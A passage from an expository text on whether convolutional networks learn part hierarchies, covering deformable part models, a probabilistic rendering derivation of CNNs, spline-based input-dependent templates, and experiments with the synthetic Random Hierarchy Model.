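Fidler and colleagues criticise neural networks for reducing everything in a unit's window to a single weighted sum, which doesn't show what caused the response. Their system instead produces a graph of detected parts that one can trace from a mug down to the edges of its handle. The criticism is fair if one has only the sum, but someone who also has all the responses in the layer below can calculate how much each contributed.

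The vocabulary was competitive for its time. On Caltech 101, a standard test with 101 object categories, a separate linear classifier using its first three layers reached 66.5% accuracy with 30 training images per category, then the best result reported for a hierarchical system. Because that classifier made the final decisions, the result provides little evidence about the learned hierarchy of whole objects. By 2014, Fidler and colleagues acknowledged that convolutional networks performed better, with about a thousand times as many weights and at least a thousand times as many training examples.

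### Parts that move at a cost

The deformable part model was a leading object detector in the years before convolutional networks took over. It has a coarse template for the whole object and several finer templates for parts. Each part has a usual position but can move, at a cost. For a whole-object template at position *s*, the score is

$$\text{score}(s) = F_0(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{P} \max_q \left[F_i(q) - d_i(q - s - v_i)\right] + b$$

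Here *F*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) is the match score of the whole-object template, *F<sub>i</sub>*(*q*) is the match score of part *i* at position *q*, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the part's usual offset from *s*, and *b* is a bias. The penalty *d<sub>i</sub>* grows with the square of the displacement, at a rate set by training. Suppose a wheel template scores 2 in its usual place, 5 one step to the right and 6 two steps to the right, and the penalty is the square of the distance. After the penalty, the scores are 2, 5 − 1 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, so the wheel adds the highest, 4, to the total score.

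In the square detector, pooling let a corner move one pixel without penalty, but no further. Here a part can move any distance, but larger displacements are penalized more. The parts still move independently. If the whole-object template stays in place and the penalty is symmetrical, moving both wheels one step to the left incurs the same penalty as moving each wheel one step away from the other.

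One set of templates can't cover both the side and the front of a car, so the model has several sets, called components, and uses the highest score among them. Its templates traditionally match histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, which summarise the directions of edges in each small cell of the image.

### The same detector as a network

In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) showed that every step of this calculation can be written as a network layer. Matching the whole-object and part templates at every position is ordinary convolution. Finding the best place for each part becomes a new kind of pooling, which subtracts the penalty before taking the maximum. Standard max pooling is the special case where the penalty is zero inside a fixed window and infinite outside it.

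The next layer stacks the whole-object map and the *P* pooled part maps into *P* + 1 channels and applies what Girshick and colleagues call an object geometry filter. In each channel, this filter has a single weight of 1 at the part's usual position and zeros everywhere else. The top unit of the square detector has the same form, with one nonzero weight per type of corner. The last step takes the maximum over components.

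The conversion is exact because the detector finds the best placement in a fixed number of steps. It would not work for models whose parts constrain one another in loops, because such models need repeated approximation.

Girshick and colleagues then replaced HOG with features from the fifth convolutional layer of a network like AlexNet, already trained to classify photographs. They tested the detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The usual measure, mean average precision, is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms.

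| Features | Part templates per component | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Fifth layer | none | 43.3% |
| Fifth layer | 4 | 44.2% |
| Fifth layer | 8 | 44.4% |
| Fifth layer, with max pooling | none | 45.2% |

Adding eight part templates raised the score by 8.5 percentage points with HOG features but by only 1.1 with the network's features. Girshick and colleagues suspected that the fifth-layer channels already acted as parts. Some channels responded to cat heads, human faces or the upper left quarter of a circle. They therefore removed the part templates, applied max pooling to the channels and trained a whole-object template on the result. This model had the best score in the table.

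That supports their explanation only indirectly. Each fifth-layer response depends on a region 163 pixels across, so the features might capture enough of the object to make extra templates redundant even if few channels corresponded to parts. The best version is also the hardest to interpret, because a whole-object template of 4 by 12 cells over 256 channels has 12,288 learned weights, with no constraint that most of them be zero. A geometry filter for eight parts has only nine nonzero weights, all equal to 1.

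Even in 2014, these results were not the best available. A comparable version of R-CNN, which used a convolutional network to classify candidate regions of the image, scored 44.2% and ran about 20 times slower. With further training for detection and a step to adjust the bounding boxes, R-CNN reached 58.5%. Some later researchers built explicit parts back into networks, mostly to make them easier to interpret.

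### What the numbers mean in each model

| Model | What its learned numbers record | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron | How active each feature was, at each place in the window, in the patterns a channel won | Competition between channels, without labels |
| HMAX | The response expected from each feature | A copy of the responses to one view |
| Shape vocabulary of Fidler and colleagues | Which parts occur together, where, and with how much variation | Counts over many images, with labels for the higher layers |
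| Deformable part model | Which local patterns distinguish the object, and how much displacement costs | Training on images with boxes around the objects |

The numbers in the first three models describe images the system has seen. A deformable part model's templates have to separate objects from everything else, so a large weight means that a pattern is useful for detection, perhaps because it is rare elsewhere, even if it is not especially typical of the object. A convolutional classifier's weights are similarly trained to separate classes, so they are closer in meaning to a deformable part model's weights than to the counts in a shape vocabulary.

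None of the four methods guarantees that a part belongs to the object rather than its usual surroundings, such as the asphalt under a car. But in the explicit designs, each number has a defined role. The parameters of a deformable part model, for example, show where each part should be and how far it can move from there, without any need to run the model. An ordinary convolutional network mixes appearance, position and tolerance to movement in the same weights.

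### The comparison with the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from simple cells that respond best to the same kind of bar in slightly different places, and that later cells combine these responses to detect more complicated features. Fukushima extended this hierarchy to cells that respond to whole objects, citing neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that respond to shapes such as a hand. He also admitted that the hierarchy could not be entirely correct, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, rather than through simple cells.

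After monkeys learned to recognise a paperclip, some of their inferotemporal neurons responded selectively to it over an average of 42 degrees of rotation, compared with 31 degrees in the HMAX model. The monkeys had seen the clip rock back and forth by 15 degrees during training, so the neurons' range for a single fixed view is probably narrower and closer to the model's. The neurons and the model also tolerated similar changes in size. These results support HMAX as an account of how much change the neurons tolerate, but many other circuits could produce the same ranges.

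In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose that every cortical column learns models of whole objects, even in the first visual areas. Cortical columns are groups of neurons less than a millimetre across that recur throughout the cortex. Each column learns by combining what its small patch of the eye or skin senses with information about how that patch moves. The theory rejects the idea that the cortex assembles objects only at the top of a hierarchy.

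On this account, the connections between regions link one whole object to another. A lower region might represent a logo while a higher one represents the mug it is printed on. A single position, angle and size would not describe the link, because a logo can bend or stretch to follow the mug's surface. Hawkins and colleagues therefore propose that the brain learns it point by point, matching places on the logo to places on the mug. Two regions could handle many levels this way, first representing a dog and its head and then, as attention shifts, the head and an eye. These parts are themselves objects, as in the stricter kind of part hierarchy that feature channels do not provide.

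Hawkins and colleagues cite some anatomical evidence. Higher visual regions receive input that bypasses the lower ones, and the first regions for sight, hearing and touch are directly connected to one another. This counts against a strict sequence from edges to objects, but it doesn't show that early regions store whole objects. To support that claim, they cite experiments that decoded complex objects from activity in early visual areas, though other researchers often explain those results by feedback from higher regions. Border-ownership cells are better evidence. They respond to an edge according to which side the object is on, and they seem to do so too quickly for feedback alone to explain. However, a cell can signal the object's side without the region containing a model of the object.

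Hawkins and colleagues predict that when someone attends to a part of a larger object, two neighbouring regions should represent the part and the whole at the same time. Nobody has shown this yet, and according to the August 2026 revision of their paper, their proposal for learning compositional objects has not yet been tested in a computational model. If they are right, how the brain works is a poor reason to expect a trained network to build objects from edges and parts. This would not affect the detection results of Girshick and colleagues, which come from the network itself.

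## A convolutional network derived from a model of how images are made

Fukushima, Fidler and the other researchers in the last section started from parts and decided what each number in their systems would mean. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016) instead described a random process that could produce an image, then worked out how to find the object most likely to have produced a given one. Under certain assumptions, the steps of that calculation are the steps of a convolutional network. If trained networks met those assumptions, every weight would represent either the brightness of a pixel or the strength of a part in a template.

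### One patch of an image

The simplest version of the process, which Patel and colleagues call the Rendering Mixture Model, has one level and produces a small patch. It makes three random choices. The first is a class *c*, such as a horizontal bar. The second is a nuisance *g*, which covers everything that changes the appearance but not the class, such as position or pose. The third is a switch *a*, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Each class and nuisance together have a template *μ<sub>cg</sub>*, a list of pixel values, and the patch is

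$$I = a\,\mu_{cg} + \text{noise}$$

When the switch is off, the patch contains only noise. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015) explain in *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the switch is there because patches overlap, so without it two templates could render the same pixels. In a realistic process, switching one template on would force its neighbours off. The model instead treats the switches as independent, an approximation that keeps the calculation simple.

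### Matching, ReLU and pooling

Patel and colleagues classify a patch by finding the combination of *c*, *g* and *a* that best explains it. Exact classification would require adding up the probabilities of all the nuisances for each class. Using only the best nuisance is reasonable when there is little noise, because one explanation is then far more probable than the rest.

They also assume that the noise is Gaussian, with the same variance *σ*² at every pixel. The log-probability of a patch is then, apart from a constant, minus its squared distance from the template divided by 2*σ*². Expanding the square gives

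$$-\frac{\|I - a\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = a\left(\frac{\mu \cdot I}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - \frac{\|I\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term is the same for every explanation, so it drops out. With the switch on, the remaining terms form an ordinary template match. The weights are the template divided by the noise variance, *w* = *μ*/*σ*², and the bias, *b* = −‖*μ*‖²/2*σ*², penalizes templates with large pixel values. If "on" and "off" are not equally likely beforehand, *b* also includes the logarithm of their odds.

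With the switch off, the score is 0. The better of the two settings therefore scores

$$\max(0,\; w \cdot I + b)$$

and this is a ReLU unit. If the nuisance is a shift in position, the templates for a class are shifted copies of one another. Matching a shifted template against the image gives the same score as matching the original template at the shifted position, so all these matches together are a convolution. Choosing the best position is max pooling.

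For example, let the template be three white pixels in a row and let *σ*² be 1. Each white pixel has a weight of 1, and if a bar and a blank patch are equally likely beforehand, the bias is −1.5. A patch with only two of the three pixels white scores 0.5, since a bar with one wrong pixel is a better explanation than a blank patch with two. If the chance of a bar falls to about 38 in 100, the bias becomes −2, as in the hand-built square detector, and the two explanations for this patch are equally likely. The derivation also explains why that detector's bars ignored extra white pixels. Pixels outside the bar should be black under both explanations, so a white pixel there counts equally against both.

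### Many levels

The full model, the Deep Rendering Mixture Model, produces an image in stages. To render a face, it first sets the person's identity and the face's overall position and pose. At the next level it adds details, such as where the left eye is and whether it is open or closed, and it continues with finer details down to the pixels.

Each level has an intermediate image, whose entries are strengths of features rather than brightnesses. To get to the level below, the process takes each feature that is switched on, multiplies the feature's template by its strength, moves the result to one of four nearby positions, and adds up whatever overlaps. One can write each level as a table of weights *Λ* that depends on the nuisances chosen there. The rendered image, before noise, is the product

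$$\mu_{cg} = \Lambda^{(1)}_{g^{(1)}}\, \Lambda^{(2)}_{g^{(2)}} \cdots \Lambda^{(L)}_{g^{(L)}}\, \mu_c$$

where *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the coarse template for the class. Multiplied out, each pixel is a sum over all routes from the class down to that pixel, as with expanded weights, except that a route counts only if every switch along it is on.

A model with levels needs far fewer numbers. With a single level, every class needs a separate template for every combination of nuisances. If the image has *D* pixels, there are |*C*| classes, and level *ℓ* has |*G<sup>ℓ</sup>*| possible nuisances, that takes

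$$D\,|C| \prod_{\ell} |G^{\ell}|$$

numbers. With separate levels, each nuisance needs only a table connecting its own level to the one below, so the total is a sum, |*G<sup>ℓ</sup>*| × *D<sup>ℓ−1</sup>* × *D<sup>ℓ</sup>* for each level, where *D<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the number of entries at level *ℓ*, plus the class templates. Suppose every level has 100 entries and ten possible nuisances, and there are ten classes. Three levels then need 301,000 numbers instead of a million, and six levels need 601,000 instead of a billion. Sharing templates across positions reduces the total further.

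### One search becomes many small ones

Having fewer parameters would help little if classification still required trying every combination of feature states. If each of 100 features can be off or in one of four positions, a single level has 5<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>70</sup>.

Patel and colleagues avoid this by splitting the score at the first level. Let *u<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the match between the image and the template for feature *i* at position *t*, and let *z<sub>i</sub>* be the strength that the levels above give to that feature. If all rendered images have the same overall size, so that the bias terms can be ignored, the score of an explanation is

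$$\sum_i z_i\, a_i\, u_i(t_i)$$

Each switch and each position appears in only one term of the sum, so one can choose them separately for each feature. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is not negative, it can also be taken outside the maximum:

$$\max_{a,\,t}\; z_i\, a\, u_i(t) = z_i \max_t \max(0,\, u_i(t))$$

The maximum on the right depends only on the image and the template, so it can be calculated once, before anything is known about the object, and used for every class. The results form the input to the next level, where the same step applies. Each round consists of a convolution, a ReLU and max pooling. After the last round, an inner product with each *μ<sub>c</sub>* gives the class scores, so a single pass through a network replaces the enormous search.

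### When a maximum cannot move past a weight

The derivation depends on that condition on *z<sub>i</sub>*. Ignoring the switch, suppose a feature matches with a score of 1 in one position and 3 in another. With a weight of 2, the best total is 6, whether one multiplies before or after taking the maximum. With a weight of −1, the two positions contribute −1 and −3, so the best total is −1, but taking the maximum first and then multiplying gives −3. A negative weight reverses the order of the options, so pooling discards the score of 1 that would have given the best total.

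The mistake can change the predicted class. If a rival class scores −2 by either method, the full search selects the first class, at −1, but the network selects the rival. In *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2019), Nguyen, Ho and colleagues prove more generally, for a successor to this model, that the network's score for a class is never higher than the best possible score, and that the two are equal whenever all the intermediate images are nonnegative.

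In the 2015 version, Patel and colleagues state the condition only in a footnote to the rule for moving a maximum. The 2016 version explicitly assumes that no entry of any intermediate image is negative. This is a condition on the strengths of features, but the switches make it nearly a condition on weights as well. If a feature can be on by itself, its template can be all that the level below contains, so the template can't have negative entries. In effect, all weights above the first layer have to be nonnegative. First-layer weights are exempt because they produce pixels, which the assumption doesn't cover.

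Without the assumption, Patel and colleagues derive what they call a signed convolutional network. Each layer must compute results for every possible pattern of signs in the layer above. A second, top-down pass, which ordinary convolutional networks lack, then selects the right results.

Trained networks such as InceptionV1 have many negative weights above the first layer. These weights don't imply that the networks are doing the search badly, because a negative weight can act as a veto, which the rendering model doesn't allow. Suppose a unit should stay off whenever a certain feature appears nearby. The network is then right to take the strongest match for that feature and count it against the unit, as it does with its −3. In the rendering model, the search would switch the feature off and score 0, because it can choose whichever explanation scores highest.

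Patel and colleagues also describe a variant in which each level adds a small change to a template instead of multiplying it by weights. This avoids the sign problem because max(*p* + *q*, *p* + *r*) = *p* + max(*q*, *r*) whatever the signs. If the branches are well separated, the search becomes a decision tree, a series of choices that each narrow down the answer. But Patel and colleagues compare the process to evolution, with each template a mutation of its ancestor, so the variant's levels form a hierarchy of categories, not of parts.

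### Freeing the weights

Even with nonnegative features, the rendering model does not fully match an ordinary convolutional network. Each set of weights in the rendering model is a template divided by the noise variance, and the bias follows from the template's size, whereas the weights and biases of a convolutional network are free parameters. Patel and colleagues account for this difference with a step they call discriminative relaxation.

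They begin with a model trained to make both the images and their labels probable. They then train only for the probability of each label given its image. Finally, they drop the equations that tied the weights and biases to templates, which leaves an ordinary classifier. They point out that the free weights can now compensate if real images violate the model's assumptions. To the extent that the weights do this, though, they are no longer templates.

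Suppose the only classes are cars and trucks, and both have wheels. In the rendering model, both class templates have a positive entry for wheels because the model draws wheels on both. A relaxed classifier's decision depends only on the difference between the two scores, so its weights on wheels could be 1 and 1, 0 and 0, or −1 and −1 without changing how any image is classified. Reading the last pair as templates would lead to the false conclusion that neither cars nor trucks have wheels.

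If a rendering process has nonnegative features, a convolutional network with weights copied from its templates finds the best explanation of an image. But the derivation doesn't show that a network with the same architecture has such weights. The architecture is the same whatever the weights are, and the relaxation removes the only equations that connected the weights to templates.

Patel and colleagues tested the model both by training it directly and by looking for its predictions in ordinary networks. On handwritten digits, a five-layer version that kept the nonnegativity assumption had an error rate of 0.89%, compared with 0.81% for a convolutional network of the same layout. Their best version reached 0.57% with only 100 labelled digits, by also learning from 60,000 unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a nine-layer version trained with all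 the labels had an error rate of 11.37%, compared with 9.27% for a similar convolutional network. These are good results for a constrained model, but they don't show what ordinary training produces.

The evidence from ordinary networks is weaker. The theory predicts that a network trained only to name objects should also learn about nuisances such as position, pose and lighting. Patel and colleagues trained one on computer-generated images of objects such as cars and cats, and found that linear classifiers could recover all three from its layers. They also point out that images optimised to activate a class often contain the object several times in different poses. Both findings fit the theory, but a network could encode pose without storing part templates, and any network that adds up evidence from local patterns would respond strongly to several copies of an object.

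Nguyen and colleagues list further limitations of the earlier model. Its nuisances are all independent, so whether one eye is open has no bearing on whether the other is. They write that the network derived from it therefore lacks biases. Their successor model links the nuisances, and its biases represent prior expectations about them. But it keeps the nonnegativity condition and the relaxation, and they warn that it may not generate good-looking images. That is a significant weakness if its templates are meant to describe how objects look.

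### A template that depends on the image

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, found a connection between networks and templates that holds for any weights. They treat each unit as a max-affine spline, which means the largest of several weighted sums, each with its own constant:

$$s(x) = \max_r\; (\alpha_r \cdot x + \beta_r)$$

A ReLU unit outputs the larger of *v* · *x* + *b* and 0, and a max pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so both have this form.

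For any particular image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and each pooling unit passes on one of its inputs. Once these choices are fixed, the network does nothing but multiply and add, and all its layers collapse into one. The class scores, before they are turned into probabilities, are

$$f(x) = A[x]\,x + B[x]$$

where *A*[*x*] contains one template for each class and *B*[*x*] one constant for each class. The square brackets indicate that both depend on the image. Nearby images for which every unit makes the same choice share the same templates, and they form a region. Crossing into another region changes at least one of the choices.

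These templates are expanded weights with the blocked routes left out. The unit that responds to an edge in either direction, with output |*v* · *x*|, had expanded weights of zero. Its input-dependent template is *v* for an edge with the bright side on the left and −*v* for the reverse, so it shows the edge that is present. The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels gives such a template. Researchers already displayed these gradients as "saliency maps", and Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that, for piecewise linear networks, the maps give the template exactly rather than approximately.

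### Greedy matching

Balestriero and Baraniuk also describe the layer-by-layer computation as "hierarchical, greedy template matching". Each layer takes the largest value available to each of its units, regardless of how later layers will weight it. This is efficient, but it need not give the highest total score. They prove that it does give the highest total score if, in every layer after the first, the weights are nonnegative and a larger input never lowers the output, as with ReLU and pooling.

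This is essentially the condition that Patel and colleagues needed, derived differently. A convex function never curves downwards, and the maximum of several weighted sums is convex. Adding convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function, but a negative weight turns a function upside down, so the sum may no longer be convex. Here too, training adjusts the weights to work with the greedy procedure and doesn't reward the network for approximating a more thorough search, so "greedy" should not be taken as a criticism of trained networks.

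### What the templates look like

Balestriero and Baraniuk displayed the templates of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. For a photograph of an aeroplane, they could see an aeroplane, or its negative, in the templates for different classes, although the templates could also look rather incoherent. Another of their results suggests that the aeroplane may only reflect the input photograph, rather than an idea of an aeroplane stored in the network. They considered an idealised network, flexible enough to have any template for any training image, and limited the total size of its templates. The best template for the correct class is then a scaled copy of the input image. The best templates for the other classes are negative copies, each a ninth as large when there are ten classes. In real networks, they found that increasing the size of the network brought the templates closer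 to this pattern.

The constant *B*[*x*] also matters. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without biases, and with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses using averages over the training images. They then classified test images with the full score and with the templates alone.

| Training | Accuracy with full score | Accuracy with templates alone |
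|---|---|---|
| No biases or batch normalisation | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases only | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Biases and batch normalisation | 80.6% | 34.6% |

In the most accurate network, the templates alone predict the answer poorly. The constant changes with the set of active units, so it is not a fixed bias toward some classes. A saliency map does not show this part of the score.

### Why this is not yet a part hierarchy

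Like expanded weights, an input-dependent template does not show how the network grouped the pixels. For an intact outline, the square detector that uses corners and the one that uses sides have identical templates. Damaging the outline and seeing which pixels drop out of the template together reveals more, but this is an experiment on the network's behaviour with chosen images.

The result also holds for every piecewise linear network, including one with random weights or one that has memorised whole photographs. Finding input-dependent templates in a network is therefore no evidence that it has learned parts.

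There are also too many templates for anyone to read. A layer of *K* ReLU units can divide its input space into as many as 2<sup>*K*</sup> regions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows that even a two-dimensional slice through the input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies contains a very large number of regions. The templates of different regions are related, because the network's output can't jump at a boundary. But the formulas for the templates become unwieldy beyond two layers, and Balestriero and colleagues describe simplifying them as an open problem.

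A part hierarchy also needs parts that recur, so that a wheel is the same feature in a red car and a blue one. A separate template for each region does not guarantee this. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in a related setting by comparing two ways to compress and reconstruct data. The more accurate method chooses a new set of directions for each region, so the first number in one region's code is unrelated in meaning to the first number in another's. The other method, a sparse autoencoder, learns one sparse dictionary and uses it for every region. It reconstructs the data less accurately, but the dictionary's entries can keep their meaning from one region to the next.

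A convolutional network also reuses the same units and weights in every region, which lets a modest number of units produce so many templates. If it has reusable parts, they must be in the units or combinations of units, and in the weights between them.

The spline account is still in use. *Curvature Tuning* (2025) builds on it to steer trained models with a single parameter and no further training. *AffineLens* (2026) aims to capture the piecewise linear functions that networks compute, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the theory as background for studying unusually large responses. None of this work depends on whether the network has learned parts.

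The rendering model seems to have had less direct influence lately, but work on deriving networks from a process that generates data has continued. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) discusses a result that U-Nets, convolutional networks with a path down to coarse features and another back up to fine ones, can approximate belief propagation on data generated by a hierarchy. Belief propagation passes probabilities between levels instead of keeping only the best option, so it does not need to move a maximum past a weight. This result, too, concerns what a network can compute, and finding out whether networks learn to do it requires training them on such data.

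## Networks trained on data with a known hierarchy

The photographs in a training set come with labels such as "car", but not with a list of each object's parts and the parts of those parts. A researcher who suspects that a network has learned this hierarchy therefore has nothing to check it against. With artificial data, the researcher can define the hierarchy, train a network on inputs and labels alone, and then compare the network's layers with the known hierarchy.

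### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of data with a known hierarchy. To produce an input, the model starts with one of *n<sub>c</sub>* classes and replaces it with *s* high-level features. It then replaces each of those with *s* features from the level below, and so on. After *L* rounds, the resulting row of *d* = *s<sup>L</sup>* symbols is the input. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* features.

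Every class and every feature has *m* versions, each a different sequence of *s* lower-level features, and the model samples one at random each time. Cagnetta and colleagues call versions of the same feature synonyms. In pictures of vehicles, for example, a spoked wheel and a solid wheel would be synonyms. A class or feature can therefore appear as any of its versions, but all the parts of that version must be present.

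The rules are drawn at random before any data is produced and stay fixed. The only restriction is that no sequence can be a version of two different features, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the symbols to the class without guessing.

As an example, take ten classes, ten features at each level, ten versions of each, two parts per whole and three levels. An input then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symbols. Ten features form 100 ordered pairs, and the ten features or classes on the level above use all of them, ten each. To produce one input, the model picks a version seven times: once for the class, twice on the next level and four times on the lowest. The number of possible inputs is

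$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{\frac{d-1}{s-1}} = 10 \times 10^7$$

or 100 million. The rules, by contrast, fit into three tables of 100 entries each. In this example, every possible row of eight symbols is a valid input and all are equally likely, so without the labels the data would look like pure noise.

### How many examples a network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data and recorded when they began to classify new inputs correctly. Networks with two layers, in which every hidden unit receives the whole input, needed a number of examples proportional to *P*<sub>max</sub>, which meant seeing a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. This was true even when the networks only had to reduce their error rate to 70% of that from random guessing.

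The deep convolutional networks had templates that covered exactly *s* neighbouring inputs without overlapping, so their layers matched the levels of the data. For these, the standard was an error rate below a tenth of that from guessing. The number of examples they needed closely followed

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

which gives 10 × 10<sup>3</sup> = 10,000 in the example, or one in every 10,000 possible inputs. With a fourth level, the number of possible inputs rises to 10<sup>16</sup>, but the predicted number of examples rises only to 100,000. The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the law.

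Deep networks without convolution also learned the task, though they seemed to need about 2<sup>*L*</sup> times as many examples, which would be 80,000 here. An architecture that matches the data's hierarchy therefore helps but isn't necessary.

An architecture that matches the data's hierarchy isn't sufficient for learning it either. A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight barely moves from its random starting value. In this "lazy" regime, the units in effect keep their initial features, and training only learns how to combine them. Cagnetta and colleagues tested lazy convolutional networks whose layers matched the data. Their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly every possible input. With little data, they did about as well as the other networks because they too could use direct links between symbols and labels, but they could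 not build a second level of features on top of the first. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, lazy deep networks also failed to learn efficiently when another deep network with the same architecture supplied the labels.

### Which version of a part was it?

The law fits the idea that deep networks find the hierarchy, but a count of examples doesn't show what happens inside them. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore measured whether a layer distinguishes between synonyms. They replaced every group of symbols in an input with a random synonym and recorded how much the layer's responses changed. They then divided this by the change from switching to an unrelated input:

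$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \| f_k(x) - f_k(x^{(l)}) \|^2 \rangle}{\langle \| f_k(x) - f_k(y) \|^2 \rangle}$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the list of responses in layer *k*, *x*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the input after the swaps at level *l*, *y* is another input, and the angle brackets stand for averages. A synonym sensitivity of 1 means the swaps change the layer's responses as much as using a different input would. A value of 0 means the layer responds the same way to all versions.

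With too few training examples, the layers responded differently to synonyms. Around *P*\* examples, this sensitivity dropped along with the error rate. From the second layer on, the network's responses did not depend on which of the synonymous lowest-level groups it received. From the third layer on, they also did not depend on the choice of synonym one level up, and so on.

The better evidence is the order in which sensitivity to the swaps falls, starting with swaps of the smallest groups. Low sensitivity in the last layer would prove little by itself, because the swaps never change the label and any accurate classifier has to ignore them by that point.

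The first layer can't give all versions of a feature the same score on its own. In the example, a first-layer template has 20 weights, one for each of the ten symbols in each of two places. Those weights would have to satisfy 90 equations to give equal scores to the ten versions of each of the ten features. The first layer could instead detect particular pairs, and the second could add up those that are synonyms. In that case, someone who expected each layer's units to correspond to one level of the hierarchy would look for the lowest features one layer too early.

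Synonym sensitivity also requires a list of synonyms, which nobody has for photographs. It measures the invariance of a whole layer, without identifying the units or weights responsible.

### Parts have to predict the label

The labels don't identify synonyms, so the network has to learn them indirectly. Cagnetta and colleagues explain how this is possible with a counting argument. In the example, each pair of symbols occupies the first two places in one out of 100 inputs. If the pair carried no information about the class, 10% of those inputs would belong to each class. Because the rules are random, the actual shares typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points. Synonyms have exactly the same shares, because once the feature is fixed, the choice among its synonyms doesn't depend on the class. Pairs with matching shares are therefore probably synonyms.

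A small training set hides these differences. Among 10,000 examples, the pair occupies those places about 100 times, or about ten times per class, and chance alone changes each of these counts by about √10, or 3. The real differences are also about 3. With fewer examples they disappear in the noise, and with more they stand out. In general, the relative sizes of the real differences and the noise are

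$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{n_c\, m v}{P}}$$

and they are equal when the number of examples *P* is *n<sub>c</sub>m<sup>L</sup>*. This is the same number that the experiments gave.

The counts can also be seen in the weights, at least in a simplified case. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only one group of symbols, with a separate input for each possible group. After one step of training, the change in each weight depends only on how often that group occurred with each class. Synonyms have the same counts, apart from noise, so they get nearly the same weights. A person could therefore find synonyms by looking for inputs that every unit weights alike.

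A procedure that alternates single training steps with explicit clustering of similar groups needs fewer examples, about √*n<sub>c</sub>* × *m<sup>L</sup>*, or roughly 3,200 here.

To test whether the link between parts and labels is necessary, Cagnetta and colleagues removed it by choosing rules that make every group equally common in every class, at every position and level. The simplest case is parity, where the label is whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity has a hierarchy in which 01 and 10 are the two versions of "odd", 00 and 11 are the two versions of "even", and the same rules combine the results. But half of all rows that start with 01 are odd and half are even, so the pair alone doesn't help predict the label. On such data, deep convolutional networks mostly did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.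 For a network to learn a part hierarchy from labels, the parts therefore also have to be informative about the label on their own.

### A proof for training one layer at a time

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn the whole hierarchy. The counting argument explains the law but does not prove this. The network needs about *m<sup>L</sup>* examples, multiplied by factors that grow much more slowly in the cases they consider.

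Each layer of Ren and colleagues' network passes a group of *s* neighbouring inputs through a fixed, random nonlinear function. This makes different groups nearly orthogonal, meaning that a template for one scores close to zero on the others. The layer then multiplies the result by its weights, the only part that training changes. Ren and colleagues train the first layer to predict the label from the first group alone. They then fix its weights, use its outputs as the inputs to the next layer, and repeat. Training each layer on its own is an ordinary regression problem with a single best solution, so gradient descent reliably finds it by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error. One group per layer is enough because the same rules apply at every position, and the top level has only one group, which covers the whole input.

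The proof has several conditions:

- Each feature has the same number of versions, and no group is a version of two features.
- No valid group is much rarer than the others.
- Groups that are not synonyms have noticeably different label probabilities.
- The researcher knows *s* and can match the network's layers to the tree.

The third condition rules out parity. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules are very likely to satisfy this condition if all features are equally common in the first position of a group and the other sizes grow at suitable rates as the inputs get longer.

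The lowest layer needs most of the training examples. With each step away from the label, the differences in label probabilities shrink by a factor of about √*m*, so a layer needs *m* times as many training examples as the one above it. In the three-layer example, the ratio is 1,000 to 100 to 10, from lowest to highest. Errors do not build up from layer to layer, because requiring more accuracy from one layer only slightly raises the accuracy needed from the layer below.

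The proof doesn't cover the usual method of training all layers at once, and the failure of shallow networks has been shown only in experiments. But the learning doesn't seem to depend on one training method. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), a network called CLAPP, trained without passing errors back through its layers, learned the same kind of hierarchy from a similar number of examples.

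### Stand-ins for the true rules

A network can classify every input correctly without containing a copy of the rules. Ren and colleagues point out that it is impossible in general to recover the exact rules from inputs and labels. One obstacle is that the intermediate features never appear in the data, so swapping the names of two of them throughout the rules leaves every input and label unchanged. More than one hierarchy can also compute the same function, as with the square detector.

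Each layer learns a stand-in for the feature. For every group of symbols, it outputs an estimate of each class's probability given that group. Synonyms produce the same probabilities and other groups produce different ones, which is enough for the next layer to tell the features apart.

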